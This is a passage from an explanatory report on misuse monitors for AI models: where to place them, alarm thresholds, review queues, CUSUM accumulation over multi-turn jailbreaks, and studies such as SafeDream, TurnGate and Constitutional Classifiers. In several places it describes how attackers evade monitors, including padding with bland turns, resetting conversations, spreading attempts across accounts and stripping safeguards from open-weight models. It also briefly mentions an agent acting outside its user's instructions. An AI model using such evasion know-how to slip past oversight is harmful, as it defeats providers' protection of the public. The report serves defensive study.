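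### Adding time to the objective

Later work on decoys relaxes that assumption. *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, 2024) studies Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions. A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake account or machine that raises an alert when an attacker touches it. The attacker's goal is a domain administrator account, which gives control of the network.

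Their defender maximises the time between the first decoy the attacker touches and the takeover of the administrator account. They call this interval the response time, although it runs from the alarm to the harm and is therefore a lead time. With at most b decoys, the objective is

maximum over C of [ minimum over paths p of T(p, C) ],

where T(p, C) is that interval on path p. As before, one path without a decoy makes the value zero.

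The links in this graph appear and disappear, because a user who logs in to a computer leaves credentials there that an attacker can steal until the user logs off. The attacker can therefore shorten the defender's warning by choosing when to touch a decoy. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker must wait for a link to open and will reach the goal at time 7 whether it touches the decoy before or after waiting. The defender gets five units of warning if the attacker touches the decoy at time 2 and then waits, but only two if the attacker waits first and touches it at time 5. Someone misusing an AI system could likewise finish all the slow work elsewhere before making the one request likely to cause an alarm.

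Ngo and colleagues prove that finding the best placement is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They instead search for good placements with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions. On one type of synthetic network, a standard version found no placement that covered every path, so it scored zero, while an improved version averaged 4.5 time units. These units come from the model and don't translate into hours for a real security team.

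Maximising lead time tends to move decoys away from the goal and towards less important accounts, where Ngo and colleagues expect them to disrupt the network less. For an AI provider, moving monitors earlier causes more disruption, because early monitors on a model interrupt a lot of harmless work, whereas honest employees have little reason to touch a decoy.

### What carries over to AI models

All of these results come from computer networks, and several of their assumptions fail for a general-purpose model.

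In Active Directory, software can extract the accounts, machines and permissions and draw them as a graph. Nobody has a comparable map of every way to misuse a model that can write code, plan purchases and explain chemistry. Even an Active Directory graph goes out of date. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, placed decoys using about 250 hours of an organisation's login records, mapped onto a synthetic network, and tested them on the weeks that followed. Ten decoys held the attacker's average success rate to 5.83 per cent. Performance worsened noticeably during a burst of new connections between hours 800 and 1,000, probably because the earlier records did not contain those links. The placement still worked well when new links appeared gradually, and Ngo suggests recalculating it periodically. An AI provider has a harder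 version of this problem whenever a new model or tool makes a new kind of attack possible.

Monitors on AI models also differ from the decoys in Ngo's model, which always fire when someone touches them. A monitor's miss rate changes as attackers learn which wording gets past it, and a monitor of activations may need retraining when the provider updates the AI model.

The worst-case objective also fails, because it requires the defender to cover every path, and a provider can't cover paths that run through a competitor's model. Strictly applied, every possible placement would score zero under it. A provider instead needs to weight paths by how often attackers are likely to use them and maximise the expected share of attacks it stops. Those weights are guesses, and they change when one path becomes risky and attackers move to others.

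Some of the theory still applies. A monitor is more useful at a step that many attacks share, and ignoring how attackers react makes a placement look better than it is. Li and colleagues maximise the chance of an alarm without considering how early it comes, while Ngo and colleagues maximise the warning time from decoys, which they assume never fail. A provider needs to combine these objectives and maximise the probability that at least one alarm comes early enough for it to respond.

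### An example with three monitors

Suppose a provider can watch three steps of one kind of attack, with invented figures:

- Monitor A examines planning, catches 30 per cent of attacks and leaves 40 days before the harm.
- Monitor B examines requests for technical help, catches 80 per cent and leaves 20 days.
- Monitor C examines the last step, catches 95 per cent and leaves 2 days.

A monitor can help stop an attack only if its lead time is longer than the provider's response time. If the response always works and the monitors' errors are independent, the share of attacks stopped is one minus the product of the miss rates of the monitors that meet this condition.

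| Response time | A alone | B alone | C alone | Best pair, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30% | 80% | 95% | B and C: 99% |
| 5 days | 30% | 80% | 0% | A and B: 86% |
| 25 days | 30% | 0% | 0% | A with either: 30% |
| 45 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

With a five-day response, B stops 80 per cent of attacks. Adding A raises this to 86 per cent, because the two together miss 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent. C detects nearly every attack but stops none, because its alarms come three days too late. With a 25-day response, only A gives enough warning. C has the highest recall, but it is the best single monitor only when the response takes less than two days. B is best for responses of between two and 20 days, and A for those of between 20 and 40 days.

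Response time can differ between monitors. If C can block the final request automatically, it responds in seconds and stops 95 per cent of attacks after all. Automation wouldn't help if the last step happened in a laboratory and C detected it from a supplier's report.

When lead times vary between attacks, a provider that compares only the averages can choose the wrong monitor. Suppose that B's alarms come 32 days before the harm in half of all attacks and 8 days before in the other half, with the same recall in both. The average is still 20 days, but a 25-day response is now fast enough for the first half, so B stops 40 per cent of all attacks, which is more than A.

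### When monitors miss the same attacks

The figure of 86 per cent also assumes that A catches 30 per cent of the attacks B misses, the same share as it catches of all attacks. This may well be too optimistic. Suppose that of 100 attackers, 75 are careless and 25 disguise everything they do. B catches all the careless ones and five of the others, while A catches 30 of the careless ones and none of the others. Each monitor's overall catch rate is unchanged, but B would have caught everyone A catches, so with a five-day response the two together stop 80 per cent, the same as B alone.

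A modest correlation between the two monitors is enough to produce this result. In this example it is about 0.33, with each monitor's result coded as a catch or a miss.

If A instead caught every attacker that B missed, the pair would stop all 100. The same two recall figures are therefore consistent with a combined recall of anything from 80 to 100 per cent. A provider can find the actual figure only by running both monitors on the same attacks and measuring A's recall among the cases B misses.

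Correlated errors matter even more when a provider relies on several layers to make failure rare. With a one-day response and independent errors, A, B and C together miss 0.7 per cent of attacks. If A and B also miss every attack that C misses, the three together miss 5 per cent, about seven times as many.

Shared weaknesses are plausible. Two monitors may use the same language model or have learned from the same examples, so one cover story may deceive both. Attackers can also look for such weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several layers of safeguards. When a provider adds a monitor, a mediocre one that relies on different evidence may help more than a better one that duplicates the first. Payment records, for example, don't change when an attacker rewords a request.

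### Open-weight models

If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone runs them privately, the developer has nowhere to place a monitor. The inputs, activations, reasoning, outputs and tool calls are on a machine that the user controls, and the user can delete the logs or never create any.

The user can also remove the model's own safeguards. *Signals in the Noise* cites an analysis of 8,608 collections of model files that people had modified to weaken safety training, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The original models complied with 19.2 per cent of unsafe prompts and the modified ones with 80 per cent. Downloads don't measure misuse, since one person can download many files and researchers use them too. But misuse is well documented in at least one area. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common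 tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Most of what a developer can do comes before release. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data seems to hold up better. A developer can also build an identifying pattern into the weights, which may help investigators work out which model someone used, but like the other two measures, it doesn't alert anyone to misuse.

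A hosting site can still count downloads, and a cloud company can see when a customer rents the powerful processors that the most capable models need. An expert quoted in *Signals in the Noise* put the minimum at eight to 16 graphics processors, which is beyond most home users but within reach of a well-funded group. When a model runs entirely on private machines, the only visible record may be a report from someone who encountered its effects. No existing arrangement commits a government or company to investigate such reports.

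This gap can make a provider's monitoring look better than it is. If a quarter of the attackers in the three-monitor example do everything on a private model, then with a five-day response and independent errors, A and B stop 64.5 per cent of all attacks instead of 86 per cent. If another quarter plan on the provider's service but use a private model for technical help, only A can catch them, and the total falls to 50.5 per cent. A provider that tested its monitors only on attacks carried out entirely on its own service would still measure 86 per cent.

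## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and delay

A provider has to set an alarm threshold for each monitor. Suppose a monitor gives every account a suspicion score, and an attacker's score rises by ten points a day. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 triggers the alarm three days earlier, but it also flags every harmless account that scores between 50 and 80, and those accounts usually far outnumber the attackers.

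### One harmful conversation in a million

In an invented example, people hold 10 million conversations with a model each day and 10 of them involve misuse, a base rate of one in a million. A monitor with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent flags 9 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

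precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)),

where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. When b is this small, improving recall hardly changes the result. A monitor with perfect recall would add one real alarm a day to a pile of 10,000. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

A provider can get closer to that with a cascade, in which a second, more careful check reviews whatever the first monitor flags. If the second check also has 90 per cent recall, and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it leaves about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones, so one alarm in 13 is real. However, the two checks together catch 81 per cent of misuse instead of 90.

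This calculation probably overstates how well the second check works. The first monitor has already wrongly flagged the harmless conversations that reach the second check, so they are harder than average to classify. If that check wrongly flags 10 per cent of them, 1,000 false alarms a day remain. The provider also can't look up the base rate of misuse, because it knows only about the misuse it has found.

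### How the review queue adds delay

The 108 cases left by the two checks go to human reviewers. Suppose the team can handle 120 a day, or one every 12 minutes around the clock. It has enough capacity, but alarms arrive irregularly and some cases take longer than others, so a queue still forms. In the simplest model from queueing theory, which treats the team as one fast reviewer, the average wait is

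wait = time per case × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of capacity in use. At 108 cases a day, u is 0.9 and a case waits a little under two hours. At 119 cases a day, it waits almost 24 hours. A 10 per cent rise in alarms has made the wait 13 times as long.

If more than 120 cases arrive a day, the queue grows without limit. Suppose the provider lowers the first monitor's threshold, which raises its recall to 95 per cent and its false positive rate to 0.2 per cent. The second check then passes on about 209 cases a day, so the queue grows by 89 a day. After 30 days, a new case joins a queue of nearly 2,700 and waits about 22 days. Even if the lower threshold raises the alarm three days earlier, the time margin for that case is about 19 days shorter than before.

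Reviewing the highest scores first would protect the provider against obvious attacks, but the cases added by the lower threshold would wait longest because they have the lowest scores. The provider could instead act automatically on every alarm, which would remove the queue but would also mean acting against harmless users whenever an alarm is false.

### Adding up evidence over a conversation

So far each conversation has had a single score. In a multi-turn jailbreak, an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages, and each message may look too mild to set off an alarm on its own. A monitor that adds up weak evidence across messages can detect such an attack without lowering the threshold for every message.

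The standard way to do this is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let xₜ be what the monitor measures at turn t. Some values of xₜ are more common in attacks and others in harmless conversations, and the evidence from one turn is

Lₜ = log [ probability of xₜ in an attack / probability of xₜ in a harmless conversation ].

Lₜ is positive if turn t looks more like an attack than like ordinary use. If the attack began at turn k, the total evidence for it is Lₖ + … + Lₜ. Because k is unknown, the monitor computes this total for every possible starting turn. Gₜ is the largest of these totals, or zero if they are all negative.

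The monitor doesn't need to recalculate all the totals at each turn. The largest total that started earlier is Gₜ₋₁ + Lₜ. If that is negative, the monitor restarts from zero, so Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Lₜ).

Few monitors know the two probabilities, so in practice they replace Lₜ with a score minus a baseline:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − κ), with G₀ = 0, and an alarm when Gₜ ≥ A.

Here sₜ is the suspicion score for turn t, A is the alarm threshold, and κ is the baseline, which should lie between the average score of harmless turns and that of attack turns. In this invented example, the baseline is 3 and the attack begins at turn 4.

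| Turn | Score | Score minus baseline | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | +1 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | +2 | 11 |

With A = 5 the alarm comes at turn 6, the third turn of the attack, and with A = 10 it comes at turn 9, the sixth. A threshold on single scores could not have caught the attack without also flagging the harmless turn 2, which scored as high as any turn in the attack.

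The delay roughly doubles because G rises at a fairly steady rate during an attack. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) approximates the delay for large thresholds as A divided by the average rise per turn. In the example, the average rise is about 1.8, which gives a delay of 2.7 turns for A = 5 and 5.5 for A = 10.

False alarms become rarer much faster than the delay grows. A harmless conversation reaches A only through a run of misleading scores, and every extra unit of A makes such a run less likely by a constant factor. If the monitor uses the true Lₜ, and harmless turns are independent of one another, a threshold of A guarantees an average of at least e^A turns before a false alarm. That is about 148 turns for A = 5 and 22,000 for A = 10. (The scores in the table are on a different scale, so these figures don't apply to them.)

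This exponential gain depends on the baseline κ. If κ equals the average harmless score, G doesn't tend to fall during a harmless conversation and can rise by chance. The average time to a false alarm then grows only with about the square of A, so doubling A roughly quadruples that time.

When attacks are rare, a monitor needs strong evidence from each turn to raise an alarm early. Ten million conversations of five turns make 50 million turns a day. To guarantee no more than about 100 false alarms a day, the provider needs an average of 500,000 turns per false alarm, which requires a threshold of about 13 units of evidence. If a typical attack turn adds one unit, meaning that it is 2.7 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation, the alarm takes about 13 turns, and most attackers will have finished by then. To raise the alarm by the third turn, each turn has to be about 80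 times as likely in an attack. The guarantee is conservative, so a real monitor might need less evidence, but a few mildly suspicious messages can't justify an alarm at this base rate.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Researchers often justify CUSUM by saying that it is provably optimal, meaning that no rule with at least as long an average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM is nearly optimal when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. The worst case is taken over both the time the attack begins and the data before it, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this measure of delay pessimistic.

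The theorem assumes that observations are independent, that they follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, and that the monitor knows both distributions. None of these conditions holds well for conversations with an AI model.

Turns depend on one another because people stay on a subject. If a chemistry student's third question scores high, the fourth probably will too. CUSUM treats the two scores as independent evidence, so it will raise more false alarms on such users than the formula predicts. Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998, but that result holds only in the limit as false alarms become very rare and delays long, and a five-turn conversation is far from that limit.

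An adaptive attacker is a bigger problem, because the theorem assumes that nobody chooses the data to defeat the test. In the example above, an attacker could follow each attack turn, which adds 2, with a bland one that scores 0 and so subtracts 3. G would alternate between 2 and 0 and never reach 5. The attack would need twice as many turns, but that is little extra work for an automated attacker. A monitor whose total never falls would catch this, but long harmless conversations would eventually set it off too.

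The attacker can also open a new conversation, which resets G to zero unless the monitor carries evidence over between conversations or accounts. Because attackers change their wording, the estimated distribution goes out of date, and the provider has to recalibrate its thresholds from time to time.

CUSUM can still be useful when these assumptions fail, but its performance then has to be measured experimentally. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports one such experiment outside misuse, on detecting where a model's text starts to contain false claims. It compares detectors after setting their thresholds so that each averages 100 tokens between false alarms. Otherwise, a detector could look faster just because its threshold was lower. At that setting, accumulating evidence over time shortened the detection delay by 3.4 tokens.

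### SafeDream and the price of a turn

*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, recommends that monitors report the earliest point at which the harmful objective is identifiable. Most experiments on early detection report something else, and each counts from its own starting event.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures warning time most directly. It defines detection lead as the number of turns between the alarm and the first reply that most of its three safety classifiers classify as harmful. Before each reply, its monitor computes a risk score from the internal state of the monitored model, Qwen2.5-7B, and accumulates the scores with CUSUM.

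If G is high but still below A, SafeDream also uses a small network to simulate how the conversation might continue. It simulates eight continuations with messages taken from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations, each three turns long. If the attack versions raise G much more than the harmless ones, SafeDream treats this as a sign that the model is close to complying and raises the alarm early.

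Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks. The largest, XGuard-Train, has about 30,000 conversations with an average of five turns. SafeDream's lead was 1.06 to 1.20 turns, at false positive rates of 6.6 to 8.0 per cent. They compared it with five guardrails that judge each turn separately, all of which raised the alarm after the harmful reply on average. They also retrained Qwen in three ways to resist jailbreaks and counted its refusals as alarms. The best of the three methods, TARS, had a lead of 0.31 to 0.55 turns.

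On XGuard-Train, SafeDream wrongly flagged 7.9 per cent of harmless conversations and TARS 5.9 per cent, so SafeDream may have warned earlier than TARS partly because its setting was more sensitive. That can't explain its advantage over the guardrails, which gave later warnings and more false alarms.

The team also tested SafeDream with parts removed one at a time. Without CUSUM, the lead on XGuard-Train rose from 1.11 turns to 1.49 and recall rose from 88.7 to 93.8 per cent, but the false positive rate also rose, from 7.9 to 13.8 per cent, or nearly six more false alarms per 100 harmless conversations. When the simulated futures were removed instead, the lead fell to 0.53 turns and the false positive rate rose to 10.2 per cent.

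SafeDream's lead also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. If only one of the three classifiers has to flag a reply, the first harmful reply comes earlier and the lead falls to −1.53 turns, meaning the alarm comes after the harm. If all three must flag it, the lead is 1.54 turns. SafeDream ranks above the four other methods in this comparison under each definition, so the ranking is more reliable than the claim that its alarm comes before the harm. The lead also can't be calculated for missed attacks, and SafeDream missed 11.3 per cent of the attacks in XGuard-Train.

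SafeDream's CUSUM uses the average for harmless conversations as its baseline. With that baseline, false alarms fall only with the square of the threshold. This probably matters little over five turns, but it could matter in an agent session with hundreds of steps.

### Conversation length as a false clue

DeepContext, the commercial detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built, accumulates evidence with a recurrent neural network that updates a stored summary of the conversation at each turn. The network learns from examples what to keep in the summary. This seems to work better than rereading everything. When the team gave four language models the whole conversation instead of the last five turns, three did worse and the fourth did no better, possibly because harmless early turns diluted the signs of an attack.

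The DeepContext test doesn't record when each attack succeeded, so it can't show how much warning detection gives. Albrethsen and colleagues report precision instead of a false positive rate, but their figures imply about 28 false alarms in 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5 per cent.

The jailbreaks in that test had a median of seven turns, and the harmless conversations had a median of four. A detector that keeps a running memory could therefore learn to treat length itself as a warning sign. It is unclear whether DeepContext does this, but *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows how large the effect can be.

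Researchers generated 7,525 attacks on four models using Crescendo, a technique that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. To predict which attacks would succeed, they converted each message to a point in a mathematical space, where messages with similar content lie close together, and measured the shape of the conversation's path through it. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack ranks above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

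The first AUROC was 0.991, almost entirely because a conversation's length indicated whether the attack had succeeded. Failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of each conversation, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. It was 0.65 with the first four turns and 0.61 with the first two. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier for harmful content, did no better than chance with either two or four turns.

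A weak signal therefore exists at least four turns before these attacks succeed. But the six-turn comparison leaves out every attack that succeeded sooner, nearly 90 per cent of the successful ones by the paper's figures. At two turns, the classifier identified 59 per cent of the attacks that would succeed, and its precision implies that it also wrongly flagged about 38 per cent of those that would fail. The study included no harmless conversations, so its results can't be used to estimate how often the classifier would flag an ordinary user.

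### The last turn at which blocking works

A monitor that can block replies only has to raise its alarm before the model sends the reply that completes what the attacker needs. Two kinds of monitor look for that moment by examining different things.

The Sequential Monitor, which Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a language model to judge all of a user's requests so far together. This can reveal a harmful task that someone has split into innocent-looking questions. The monitor doesn't examine the replies, so it can't detect whether the user has received anything useful.

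Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that also reads the model's next reply before the user receives it. They define the closure turn as the first turn at which the conversation, including that reply, would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. Blocking before the closure turn interrupts a conversation that is not yet dangerous, but by the following turn the user already has enough information.

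TurnGate is a small language model with four billion parameters. Its training and test data came from an automated attacker that pursued 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, 20 times each. The dataset records the turn at which the attacker had enough information to achieve its goal (closure), and pairs these 8,000 dialogues with 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical language. TurnGate was trained first on labelled turns and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for blocking exactly at closure and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless dialogue.

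On held-out dialogues, TurnGate blocked 41.4 per cent of attacks at the closure turn and 40.9 per cent before it, and missed 17.7 per cent. It also blocked 16.6 per cent of harmless dialogues. On average, its blocks came about one turn away from closure. About half of its successful blocks therefore gave no turns of warning, but they still prevented the harm because they took effect immediately.

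The Sequential Monitor did worse on the same test. Using GPT-5.2, it blocked 58.8 per cent of attacks in time and 35.2 per cent of harmless dialogues. With the small model that TurnGate is built on, it blocked 16.9 per cent of attacks in time and 10.2 per cent of harmless dialogues. Unlike TurnGate, however, the Sequential Monitor had not been trained on this kind of data. TurnGate missed 50.3 per cent of cybersecurity attacks when it was trained only on chemistry.

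Shen and colleagues attribute part of TurnGate's advantage to reading the reply, but their results support this only weakly. An untrained GPT-5.2 monitor that saw the replies missed 78.7 per cent of attacks, while the Sequential Monitor, using the same model, missed 41.2 per cent. The monitor that saw the replies also blocked half as many harmless dialogues, so the two ran at different thresholds and the comparison doesn't show whether reading replies helps.

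Reinforcement learning improved TurnGate partly by making it block earlier. The share of missed attacks fell by 20 percentage points, but only seven of those points came from exact blocks, and the other 13 came from early ones. The share of harmless dialogues it blocked hardly changed, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain the improvement. Silent flags would trouble users less than early blocks, so a provider could use a low threshold for flags and a higher one for blocks.

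The team also let the attacker adapt by going back and trying another route whenever a reply was blocked or useless. The attacker succeeded 26 per cent of the time with five attempts per goal and nearly 68 per cent with 25, though the other defences did worse. The test imposed no consequences for repeated blocks, whereas a provider could close the attacker's account.

### From test sets to real traffic

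None of these monitors could screen all of a large provider's traffic and send every alarm to human reviewers. The table applies their false positive rates to the 10 million daily conversations in the invented example.

| Monitor | Warning | False positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 1.06–1.20 turns before a harmful reply | 6.6–8.0% | 660,000–800,000 |
| DeepContext | Alarm at turn 4.24 on average; lead not measured | about 3.5% | 350,000 |
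| PSYCHOPASS | Weak signal after two turns; lead not measured | Not measured on harmless use | Unknown |
| Sequential Monitor with GPT-5.2 | 58.8% of attacks blocked in time | 35.2% | 3.5 million |
| TurnGate | 82.3% blocked in time, half of them at the last possible turn | 16.6% | 1.7 million |

The false-alarm rates reported for SafeDream and TurnGate are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Both teams tested on harmless conversations about the same subjects as the attacks, which most people never ask about. If one conversation in 1,000 resembles TurnGate's harmless test cases, and TurnGate flags none of the others, it would raise about 1,660 false alarms a day. With 10 attacks a day, about one alarm in 200 would be real. That is accurate enough for the first stage of a cascade, but not for closing accounts.

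SafeDream's harmless conversations may also be too easy. GPT-4o wrote them, and Yan and colleagues replaced any in which one of their three classifiers flagged a turn. Real users have many innocent conversations that a safety classifier would flag.

Test sets with many attacks make precision look far better than it would be in use. Attacks make up 21 per cent of the DeepContext test and half of the TurnGate dialogues. DeepContext's precision was 86 per cent, but if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same at a base rate of one in a million, only about one alarm in 43,000 would be real. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would fall from 0.84 to almost zero. AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, so a high value doesn't show that a monitor is usable when misuse is rare.

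The same problem can affect how a monitor's thresholds are set. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) chooses the thresholds that give the best F1 score on a set of calibration prompts. The best threshold depends on what share of those prompts are attacks, and it is usually far too low for traffic that contains almost none. The detector flagged 29 to 31 per cent of harmless prompts from sources it had never encountered. Other studies omit the relevant false-alarm rate. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which tracks how a conversation escalates, measured wrongful refusals only on single questions, so it is unknown how often the system wrongly refuses people in long harmless conversations.

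Most of these test sets are also too small to establish the false positive rates that providers need. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 800 harmless conversations, the true rate could still be almost 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be 40,000 false alarms a day. Confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, and confirming a rate below one in a million takes about three million. TurnGate's test has about 1,200 harmless dialogues, but they come from only 60 starting questions, so it contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Large providers have enough traffic to run larger tests, but they would first have to establish that the test conversations are harmless.

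## Monitors that check each request as it is served

A monitor that screens live traffic has to be cheap to run as well as accurate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of serving it. The cascades described in the previous section reduce this cost as well as false alarms, because the more expensive check runs only on conversations that the cheaper one flags. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), nearly all of the most capable AI systems use monitoring and intervention, though with varying rigour.

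### How a cascade handles one request

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It handles a request as follows:

1. The model starts to generate an answer. At each token a probe, which is a small calculation on the model's activations, gives the exchange a suspicion score.
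2. If the score stays below a threshold, the user receives the answer and no other check runs.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, the system passes the exchange to a second classifier, a separate small language model that Anthropic trained for this task.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.
5. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses. Otherwise the answer continues, and the probe keeps running.

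In the combined score, the classifier can outweigh the probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system blocks any score above zero, the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is then 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the user gets the answer.

For a month starting in December 2025, the team ran the cascade in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the cascade's overall refusal rate was 0.05 per cent. At 10 million exchanges a day, the second classifier would examine about 550,000 and the cascade would refuse 5,000. Nearly all of those refused would be harmless if misuse is as rare as in the earlier example.

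A provider can also log a suspicious exchange that it lets through, so that a slower monitor can use it later.

### Checks before, during and after the answer

When an input check blocks a request before the model answers, the attacker gets nothing from that request. The time from detection to response is close to zero, but the attacker can still attempt the other steps of the attack.

A check on the output may have to stop an answer that the user is already reading. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, built an output classifier that runs at every token. It estimates from the text so far whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. The user keeps the text already shown. During testing, a software fault let people receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier flagged an answer. One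 report looked like a complete defeat of the safeguards until the team traced it to this fault.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that pauses text on its way to the user when the model's activations suggest that it may be about to produce harmful content. A separate check then runs, and the system either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. The threshold for pausing can be low because a false alarm only briefly delays a harmless user's answer.

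A check that runs after the user has the full answer can only warn. On the slow biological path described earlier, the warning could still come months before the harm, but in a fast cyberattack it may come after the theft.

Some monitors run alongside an agent without delaying its actions. OpenAI runs one that looks for signs that Astra is acting outside its user's instructions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. This monitor targets misalignment rather than misuse, but the timing problem is the same for both.

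### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues pair their output classifier with an input classifier in a system they call *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules separating forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, from permitted content, such as school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. The team translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, then trains both classifiers on them. The team can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

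The paper's best-known results come from two different systems. The first was a prototype, which the team opened to red teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The team invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten CBRN questions. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

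The team then trained smaller classifiers with a constitution on chemical weapons. This second system cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The evidence for its robustness comes from automated attacks, so the 3,000 hours of human testing of the first system don't show that a system with so few refusals would withstand human attackers.

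The input classifier seems to account for most of the drop in successful attacks. On a sample of the red teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time against Claude's refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

### The 2026 successor

Classifiers that check the request and the answer separately can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which examines the answer in the context of the request. This improved robustness but required more computation, so they added a first stage that requires less, and finally a probe. The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that answers more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded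 model.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the separate classifiers added about the 23.7 per cent of extra computing that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds less than 1 per cent.

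The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, red teamers would find an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time, assuming discoveries are independent.

The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent with the earlier 0.38 per cent, which came from a different set of rules and a different sample. Within their own comparison, refusals fell from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent, and the two-stage cascade without a probe refused even fewer.

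Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreaks. That result depends partly on who did the testing, since experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The search for a jailbreak may give a provider some warning. Red teamers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, and at that rate 30 hours of work would involve some 3,400 attempts. An attacker who made that many from one account would probably leave a long record of blocked requests before the first success. Spreading the attempts across many accounts could make the record harder to recognise.

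### What an activation probe is and why it is cheap

At every token, a model computes thousands of activations in each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the x values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. The model has already computed the activations in order to answer, so the probe adds only this sum. For Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights Google has published, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

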